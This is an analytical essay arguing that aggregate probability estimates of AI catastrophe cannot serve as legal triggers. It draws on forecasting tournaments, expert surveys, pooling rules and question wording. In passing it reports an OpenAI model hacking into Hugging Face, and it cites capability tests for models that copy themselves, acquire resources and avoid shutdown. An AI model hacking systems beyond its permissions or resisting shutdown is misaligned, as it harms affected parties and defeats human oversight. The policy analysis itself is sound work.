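# Why aggregate probability estimates of AI catastrophe make poor legal triggers

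## What a legal trigger requires of a probability

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often state their p(doom), the percentage chance they give to AI causing a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, treats p(doom) as a subjective probability and notes that "doom" may mean human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilization, depending on the speaker. Some published figures are very high. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50%.

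In September 2026, one such figure reached the US Congress. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Two days after the resignation, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited the 10%, wrongly crediting it to Coxon, and called for a federal agency, certification of models before release, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models.

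Khanna used the number as a reason to legislate. A more direct use would be to write it into the law as a legal trigger, meaning a condition that, once met, imposes a duty, a restriction or a halt. Suppose a legislature passed this:

*No company may train a frontier AI model while the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe exceeds 1%.*

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The statute is imaginary, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests a similar limit in the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He starts from the risk of nuclear meltdown that society might accept and arrives at a limit on the risk of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

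An official applying the 1% statute would soon run into difficulty. She would need to know what counts as a catastrophe and by when it would have to occur. She would also need an estimate and a reason to prefer it to others. Then she would have to address an order to a particular company, defend the order when the company objected, and know when to lift it.

### Two meanings of "overall"

An "overall" probability of AI catastrophe can be aggregate, pooled or both. An aggregate estimate gives one probability for catastrophe from all causes. A pooled estimate combines several people's answers, by a median, a mean or another rule. Irving's 50% is aggregate but not pooled, because it is one person's estimate across all causes. The median answer of twenty virologists about an AI-assisted pandemic is a pooled estimate, but it is domain-level, meaning that it concerns a single kind of risk.

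Combining the probabilities of separate routes to catastrophe, or pooling different assessors' estimates, can by itself decide whether the statute applies, as two invented examples show. Suppose there are three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.4%. Each is well below the threshold, but the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.996³, or about 1.2%, so training stops. Now suppose five assessors give aggregate estimates of 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 20%. Training continues if the estimates are pooled by their median, 0.5%, but stops if they are pooled by their mean, about 4.6%. If the statute didn't specify a pooling rule, whoever chose one would decide whether training stops.

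Regulators can reasonably add up risks from different causes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, then later replaced them with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three. But those are three physical consequences of one launch by one operator. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the equivalent step is largely missing for frontier AI. Developers judge their risks one at a time, and nobody has settled how to combine economic damage, mass death and violations of rights into one overall judgment, or whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

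A probability can come from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. A car insurer, for example, might start from last year's accidents per thousand drivers. The reference class is the set of cases chosen as comparable; the insurer might use all drivers in one city, or only those of the same age with the same type of car. A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief stated as a number, such as Hubinger's 10%.

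Others concern the limit an official compares it with. A risk threshold sets the limit as a probability or an amount of harm. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long set such numerical limits. A capability threshold sets the limit as something the system can do, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds in their safety policies, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The imagined statute uses a risk threshold, and officials have only subjective probabilities to compare with it.

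### Five requirements

The official's difficulties translate into five things that a probability needs before a law can switch on it:

1. a defined event and time horizon;
2. a value that competent assessors would place on the same side of the line;
3. a link to the conduct of the party under regulation;
4. reasons that officials can give to those who bear the cost;
5. a way to correct the number when evidence comes in.

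A legal trigger based on a probability must specify the event and the period it covers. *The potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (Benthall, 2026) takes its title from a phrase of the researcher Samuel Marks and asks what outcomes could be similarly bad. An official would have to decide whether they include a war that killed 100 million people, or a permanent loss of self-government with no deaths. The period matters because Hubinger's estimate of 10% over ten years, spread evenly, is just over 1% a year. That is almost exactly at a threshold of 1% a year, but ten times a threshold of 1% a decade. Khanna's version of the figure omitted the words "within the next decade".

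This is the easiest of the five requirements to meet, because drafting can fix most of the problem. A legislature can specify a death toll and a date, and it can say whether indirect effects count. Koessler and colleagues want clear rules on that last point.

Risk varies continuously, but a legal threshold either is met or isn't. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about thresholds in general and accepts the compromise, provided the threshold is based on something people can measure. Assessors can also disagree without affecting whether a statute applies. If the threshold is a 1% probability, for example, estimates of 5% and 50% both meet it. Disagreement becomes a problem when estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they do at 1%. In the most elaborate forecasting tournament on the question, the median estimate of the probability of extinction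 from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts.

If the legislature lowered the threshold to Russell's one in 100 million, every estimate quoted so far would exceed it. The law would then be a ban rather than a trigger, because its condition would be met on the day of enactment and no foreseeable evidence would lift it. A legislature that wants a ban can write one without specifying a probability. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of September 2026 would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence.

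It is also unclear who would count as competent to give the estimate. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* quotes Russell as saying that the heads of AI companies put the chance of extinction at 10, 20, 25 or even 50%, "depending on who you ask". Those answers have few consequences for the speaker today, but under the statute each would help decide whether the speaker's own company and its rivals may keep working. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. An assessor who wants a halt has the opposite incentive.

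A legal trigger needs a probability that is tied to the conduct of the company being regulated. The statute fails this requirement worst, because the probability that AI causes a catastrophe somewhere in the world depends on every developer, the attackers who might misuse their systems, governments and defenses, not just on one company's model.

Suppose a statute forbids training runs whenever the worldwide probability of catastrophe is above 1%. If the probability is 1.3%, and a careful company's next run accounts for 0.02 percentage points of that, the statute forbids the run. Cancelling it lowers the probability only to 1.28%, so the run is still forbidden, and the company can't make it lawful by acting alone. Now suppose the probability is 0.9% and a reckless company plans a run that would add 0.05 points. The total would be 0.95%, so the run is lawful. The statute therefore stops the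 safer run and permits the more dangerous one, even if everyone knows the true probability exactly.

Law has tools for this problem. One is the but-for test, which Koessler and colleagues apply to AI: a model is a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Another is marginal risk, the increase in risk that a particular system causes over some baseline. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a specified threat scenario, which comes close to combining the two. All of these apply to a particular model, and so to a company that can change it.

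Marginal-risk measures have a weakness, which is the best argument for watching the worldwide figure. If each company measures its marginal risk against its competitors' latest models, every step can look small while the total climbs, a pattern Ziosi and colleagues describe as a "boiling frog" dynamic. The law does sometimes restrict people for a condition that none of them caused alone, as when a city keeps cars off the road on days of heavy smog. But smog can be measured with an instrument, and engineers can estimate how much of it comes from traffic. No instrument measures the probability of AI catastrophe, and there is no accepted way to divide the total among companies.

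A company ordered to halt will ask why, and so will its customers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and that the forecaster must supply the explanation. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The principle matters most when a policy imposes heavy and uneven burdens, as they say restricting the open release of AI models would. A court would not, and probably should not, accept an order justified only by an expert panel's feeling that the risk is 1.3%.

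Private decisions are different, as Narayanan and Kapoor allow. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is a good basis for deciding how to spend his own time, but it would be a poor basis for forbidding somebody else's work.

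Governments can meet the demand for reasons without waiting for a reliable probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) invokes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of the threat. Someone who accepts the principle can give a company a reason that doesn't rely on the 1% estimate: the worst case is catastrophic, and nobody can rule it out.

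A legal trigger needs a probability that can be revised as evidence changes, so that halt orders can be lifted and permissions can lapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports no standardized method for calculating p(doom), so there is none for recalculating it either. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One assessor may double an estimate after the break-in while another, who expected something like it, changes nothing, and an official cannot show that either is wrong. The same problem would arise in deciding how far to lower the estimate if a company then demonstrated a better method of containment. With a capability threshold, the official could at least order the test again. Irving's full title adds that we won't know the answers "Until It's Too Late". If that is right, the evidence that would settle the matter will come too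 late to base an order on it.

### The argument in steps

The case against aggregate estimates as triggers runs as follows.

1. A probability can serve as a legal trigger only if it meets the five requirements.
2. Aggregate estimates of AI catastrophe vary among competent assessors by more than any workable margin around a legal line.
3. No data, theory or track record at present narrows that variation.
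4. Therefore aggregate estimates cannot now serve as legal triggers.
5. Domain-level estimates do better.

Premise 1 is a claim about law and legitimacy, and it is more demanding for some laws than for others. A duty to notify, for example, can be based on a rougher probability estimate than a halt can. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, so that crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run further tests.

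Premises 2 and 3 are empirical and could become false. A "workable margin" is a buffer a drafter might add, for instance by halting training only above 3% and letting it resume only below 0.3%. The buffer works if most competent estimates fall on the same side of it, but not if they fall on both sides or if it has to be so wide that the law never acts. Better evidence could bring the estimates together, and Koessler and colleagues would then give risk thresholds a larger role. But even if every forecaster agreed on 1.3%, the official would still not know which company had done anything wrong, because the estimate isn't linked to any company's conduct.

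The fifth step can fail even if the other four hold, but there are grounds for it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that splitting risk by domain may allow more quantitative limits where the data or methods are better, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) aims for testable thresholds tied to measurable probabilities. Russell, speaking to NDTV, urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence".

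There are also reasons to doubt that domain-level estimates would work. The same study of cyber threats acknowledges that there are no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that existing threshold definitions are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Loss of control over an AI system is a single domain, yet Ziosi and colleagues report that a lack of relevant historical data hinders its measurement, a problem that aggregate estimates share. If domain-level estimates fail, aggregate estimates will be no more suitable as triggers, and legislators will have to use something other than a probability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button", would pause training according to the amount of computation used because catastrophic risk is so hard to assess.

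## How far experts and forecasters disagree

The median estimates on either side of the 1% threshold, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022. The tournament ended the month before ChatGPT came out, so its estimates are dated, but the disagreement between the two groups has persisted.

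### The 2022 tournament

The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of catastrophe. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organizers, says the team spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. The tournament defined extinction as AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, and catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years.

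Participants first wrote down their forecasts in private. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that each group had to consider the other's arguments. Finally, every team saw what the other teams had concluded. Participants explained their forecasts at each stage, in more than five million words altogether. Teammates voted on whose explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

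Accuracy was harder to reward, because nobody can collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction and few participants will be alive in 2100 to collect one for forecasting survival. For dates after 2030 the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, as Hadshar explains in a summary written with the institute. Each participant also guessed what the experts and the superforecasters would answer, and the most accurate guessers scored highest. This method gives participants a reason to think hard, but it also rewards them for knowing other people's opinions, so they can score well even when the whole group is wrong.

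The medians for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, were these:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The two groups' medians fall on opposite sides of a 1% threshold in three of the six comparisons: extinction by 2050, extinction by 2100 and catastrophe by 2050. Both medians are below 1% for either event by 2030, and both are above it for catastrophe by 2100. A drafter could therefore avoid the disagreement by writing the imaginary statute around one of these last three comparisons, but that choice would also decide whether training stops. Training would stop if the event were catastrophe by 2100 and continue if it were either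 event by 2030.

Medians also hide most of the disagreement. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) used the raw data to convert each forecast of AI extinction by 2100 into an annual risk. Among the nonzero forecasts, the annual risk at the 95th percentile was 489,000 times that at the 5th. If those annual risks stay constant for the 78 years to the end of the century, the total risk is about one in a million at the 5th percentile and 37% at the 95th. Seven of the 163 forecasters, including six superforecasters, answered exactly zero. Grilo calls a zero unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident, and supposes that they meant "astronomically low".

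Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely after four months of argument. In the private first round, the median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end they were 0.38% and 3%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The superforecasters had also lowered their estimate, moving away from the experts' position. The experts' median stayed above 1% throughout, and the superforecasters' stayed below it. Karger is wary of attributing even the experts' shift to persuasion, because news during those months, such as growing attention to AI safety, could have caused it.

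Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been methodically examining clues about the distant future, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they think, and do so more freely when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were. That finding counts against the high estimates in particular, but the general explanation applies just as well to a superforecaster who has decided that AI is hype.

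By contrast, the two groups gave almost identical estimates, around 0.004%, for extinction from asteroids, solar flares and other natural causes, so experts don't give higher estimates than superforecasters for every risk.

The tournament's experts may have known too little about machine learning. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 commentary on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters. McCluskey met only a fraction of the participants, but he noticed nobody among them with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought that 59 questions were too many to debate in depth, and he never found a way to get the skeptics to look closely at recent progress. Alexander had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%. He found the tournament's results hard to dismiss and lowered his estimate to 20–25%, but could go no lower. He took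 comfort from the fact that the experts and superforecasters had also refused to defer to each other.

Listening only to the best performers is unlikely to settle the matter. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all AI experts. The lower figure is below the threshold, but it comes from only five people. Superforecasters also scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, and they are a small community whose members talk to each other a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well on the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

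### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and one subject, using an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, all domain experts. The concerned participants were referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by the effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Over eight weeks both groups read, forecast, and argued online and by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

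At the start of the project, the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many of the participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to anything they had heard during the project.

One of the organizers' four possible explanations for the gap was that the participants hadn't understood each other, which would also have answered McCluskey's complaint about the tournament. The evidence was moderately against this, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Karger sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have closed the gap when 50 to 100 hadn't.

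Another possible explanation for the disagreement was that the two sides expected different things to happen soon. If so, events would show who was right, and an official could wait for them. The participants searched for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk about tenfold, to 1%. But they gave the finding only about a 1% chance, and even after it their estimate would have been one-twentieth of the concerned group's.

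Taking into account how likely each answer was, the participants expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap (roughly 5%). This matters because a legal trigger should respond to evidence. The participants did not expect a few years of new evidence to bring the estimates together, as a legislature passing the statute might hope. Their expectation is itself a forecast, made in 2023 about questions they had thought of themselves, and the institute invited readers to find better questions.

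The two explanations that the evidence supported were differences in long-run expectations and in general worldview. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (90% among skeptics, 88% among the concerned), but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned reasoned from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

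The two groups disagree much less about the next thousand years. The skeptics put the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The gap is narrower partly because the horizon is longer, and partly because the question covered a broader set of outcomes, including a large fall in population and very low well-being. These estimates are not much help to a legislature, because a statute with a thousand-year horizon would amount to a ban under either one.

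*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) suggests that AI optimists and pessimists differ mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, rather than over values. The study used a set of language models to break down the arguments that guests on a popular technology podcast made about AI, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do at present, but they disagree over how fast its abilities will grow and whether people can recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample, but the result fits the collaboration's. A legislature can vote on how much risk to accept, but voting can't settle whether a failure will be recoverable.

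### Estimates in 2026

Surveys published in 2026 still use a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues as their benchmark. In one question, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

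People who work on AI safety give higher answers. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential security surveyed the leaders and thinkers due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The lowest answer therefore matched the median among AI researchers in 2023. All 59 answers met the 1% threshold in the imaginary statute, so a panel drawn from the summit would readily agree that training must stop.

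Some individuals give even higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. He also notes that Irving's 50% came without a time horizon. An official couldn't meaningfully compare or average these two figures.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described the risk in words instead of a number. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within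 three years. His change of mind is evidence that informed people revise their views, and it deserves more weight than another high estimate from someone who has always given one. But "high" is ambiguous. Rodriguez, interviewing Karger, wondered whether people who call AI risk high mean 2%, which is high given the stakes, or 40%.

Skeptics, including Franzen, have been just as public. According to Koçak and colleagues, LeCun argues that technological breakthroughs have always brought countermeasures, that advances in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting lead, and that personal AI assistants will filter out manipulation by other systems much as spam filters block junk mail. He therefore concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. Neither his conclusion nor Christiano's includes a percentage, so a panel that collects only percentages would leave out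 both.

Estimates from large language models agree most closely. In November 2026 Kauk put the 2023 survey question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers, five times each at every available setting. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. Newer models' answers were closer together than those of older models. In 88% of the answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

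Kauk warns against relying on the models' answers to apply a statute. An official may find them attractive because they cost little to collect, anyone can repeat the exercise, and nearly all of them fall on the same side of a 1% line. But the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which include published polls of experts on this question, and their developers then shaped how they answer. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Their answers are therefore unlikely to be independent judgments, and 241 of them may be little more than one summary of what people have already written.

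More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk leaves the explanation open. More capable models' estimates may reflect information about their own abilities, though the study doesn't show this. Whatever the cause, the pattern is a problem for the law, because an official could meet or miss a 10% trigger by choosing the model. The companies that the statute regulates would also train the models making the estimates.

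### Who gets into the sample

The groups with the highest estimates were at least partly self-selected. People who think AI is harmless rarely work in AI safety or attend a summit about it. The effect of self-selection can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before the event began. The mean answer was 50.5%, three times the AI researchers' mean. Besides self-selection, the paper points to the changed wording, the use of answer bands and more than two years of progress in AI as explanations for the difference.

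The tournament's experts were also a skewed sample. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, their 3% estimate is higher than experts in general would give.

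Selection could also have narrowed the published gap. Karger thinks that some of the most worried experts may have skipped the tournament because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing the risks than forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they were staying out because they thought the experts were wrong. If many others made the same choices, the tournament lost its most worried experts and its least worried superforecasters, and the two groups as a whole disagree more than the published results show. Nobody has measured any of these effects, so the published gap can't be corrected for them.

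People who already worry about a danger are more likely to study it, but that doesn't prove their estimates wrong, since they may also be worried because of what they have learned. A statute that relies on a panel's estimate, however, has to say who sits on the panel. Safety leaders would give an estimate of about 25%, a broad sample of AI researchers about 5%, and superforecasters well under 1%. Even allowing for differences in the questions, whoever appoints the panel has a good idea of the result beforehand.

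### Pooling the estimates

A natural response is to include everyone and combine their estimates. Suppose a statute halts training when the pooled estimate reaches 5%, and five assessors answer the same question with 0.01%, 0.38%, 3%, 12% and 50%.

The mean of the five answers is 13.1%, and the median, or middle answer, is 3%. Statisticians often prefer the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 1 and 12% becomes about 0.136. The fifth root of the product of the five odds is about 0.0174, which converts back to a probability of 1.7%. Using the mean would stop training, while using either of the other two would let it continue.

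Each rule has an advantage. If the legislature thinks any one of the five could be right and has no idea which, it should use the mean to calculate expected deaths. The median prevents one extreme estimate from determining the result. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to differences between small probabilities, such as one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, that barely affect the mean.

Each also has a weak point that an assessor with a stake in the result could use:

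- Under the mean, the most worried assessor decides alone. Training stops unless that person's answer drops below about 9.6%, whatever small adjustments the others make.
- Under the median, a new member can tip the balance. If a sixth assessor joins and says 10%, which happens to be the language models' answer, the median jumps from 3% to 6.5% and training stops.
- Under the geometric mean of odds, the least worried assessor has great power. If that person says one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the pooled estimate falls from 1.7% to 0.7%. An answer of exactly zero makes the whole product zero, and the law can never apply.

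The tournament included seven forecasts of zero, which Grilo left out before pooling. Even without them, the mean of the annual risks was about 22 times the geometric mean. If the pooled annual risks stayed constant to the end of the century, the total risk would be roughly 8.9% using the mean, 1.0% using the median and 0.4% using the geometric mean of odds. Whether the estimates met a 5% trigger would again depend on the pooling rule, and the median would fall almost exactly on a 1% trigger. Grilo correctly points out that the choice of rule matters much less than the choice of forecaster, but a factor of 22 is enough to determine whether a law takes effect.

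The case for pooling forecasts is that it works on ordinary questions. Karger cites research by Philip Tetlock in which crowds of ordinary people forecast some geopolitical events at least as accurately as experts. If one forecaster overrates a candidate's chances because of a bad poll and another underrates them because of a pessimistic news story, averaging their forecasts partly cancels the two mistakes.

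They cancel only insofar as they are separate mistakes. Let σ² be the variance of one assessor's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two assessors. The variance of the average of n assessors is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging the answers of a hundred assessors reduces the typical error to a tenth of one person's if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 71% if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, a million assessors would do hardly any better. The spread of the answers can't be used to detect a shared error, because it shifts every answer equally. The language models are the extreme case, since their answers are close together and could all be wrong by the same amount.

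There is good reason to suspect that people share errors too. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. This suggests that the estimates reflect a general outlook, which colleagues may well share. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the questions that mattered most to both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views is sensible for an individual, but it means that pooling the answers of ten assessors from one community may yield much less information than pooling those of ten independent assessors.

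The best reply is to pool the experts' and superforecasters' estimates, but that depends on their biases being about equal and opposite, which Karger doesn't think anyone is entitled to assume. Both groups could be too high if people are poor at telling one in a million from 1%, or too low if the world is changing too fast for either to keep up. He recommends running a decision with each group's number separately to see whether the outcome changes, and with the imaginary statute it does.

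## How wording and conditions change the number

Even if a legislature settles whose estimates to use, the same people can give very different numbers when the question changes. Some of the difference is measurement error, because people's answers depend on the format in which they have to write a probability. Some is legitimate, because fifty deaths and human extinction are different events and should get different estimates. The most awkward differences come from forecasters' expectations about what governments will do, including whether they will pass the law that the forecast is supposed to trigger.

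### Percentages and odds

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the organizers surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through the online platform Prolific. The graduates' median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger recalls wondering at first whether the organizers had learned anything by asking the superforecasters and experts.

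The organizers then went back to the same group with a list of events whose probabilities are known, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

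The second drop is by a factor of 600,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. Under the imaginary 1% statute, training would stop on the first answer and continue on the second. (Even the second is more than three times the most lenient limit that Russell suggests.)

The lower number may not be better considered, even though people gave it after seeing a list of events with their real probabilities. Karger says people who give a small number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and that comparisons might help. He cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI causing human extinction but put the chance at about 15%. But the list may also have misled people. When the organizers removed the rarest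 events from it, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may only have meant "very unlikely". Karger isn't sure how to interpret their answers.

The second survey also changed both the list of examples and the answer format, which went from percentages to odds. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results suggested separating the two effects by showing one group rare events as percentages and another group common events as odds. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the drop.

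As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts. They are probably less suggestible than the public, because many of them already had a view and they are more used to numbers. But even a much smaller effect could move their estimates across the statute's 1% threshold. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, so a format that cut their answers to a little under a third would bring it below 1%, while one that nearly tripled the superforecasters' 0.38% would take it above.

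Researchers can test question formats on questions with known answers. Karger suggests asking people how likely a person is to die from lightning or a falling fridge, and seeing which format produces the most accurate answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats do work better. A regulator who wanted to use small probabilities should insist on such tests. They would show how to elicit a belief about a rare event without distorting it, though a person can report a belief about AI faithfully and still be wrong.

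A badly designed answer sheet can by itself determine the legal outcome. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience chose from seven bands, the lowest of which was "under 5%", and the analysis counted everyone in that band as 2.5%. If the panel under the 1% statute used the same sheet and averaged the results the same way, its estimate could never fall below 2.5%, so training could never resume.

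### Four questions to AI researchers

AI researchers' answers also depend on the wording, though far less dramatically. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put three versions of the extinction question to different groups in their 2023 survey:

| Cause of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
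| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question describes a narrower event than the first, because AI advances could also cause human extinction without people losing control of an advanced AI system, such as through a deliberate attack. Its probability therefore can't be higher, yet the median estimate was twice as high. Each person saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the difference is probably not a fluke, because the 2022 survey produced the same two medians. People may have given higher estimates for the second question because naming a specific cause makes extinction easier to imagine.

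Limiting the question to the next 100 years left the median at 5%. Respondents may reasonably think that nearly all the danger falls within the century, or they may not have paid much attention to the time limit. A drafter choosing a date would want to know which explanation is right.

Most of these researchers also answered a fourth question, which asked them to assume that AI would become highly capable and to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, lower than the mean on any of the other three questions, even though this category is at least as broad as extinction and the question assumed powerful AI. Having to assign some of the 100% to good outcomes may have lowered the number.

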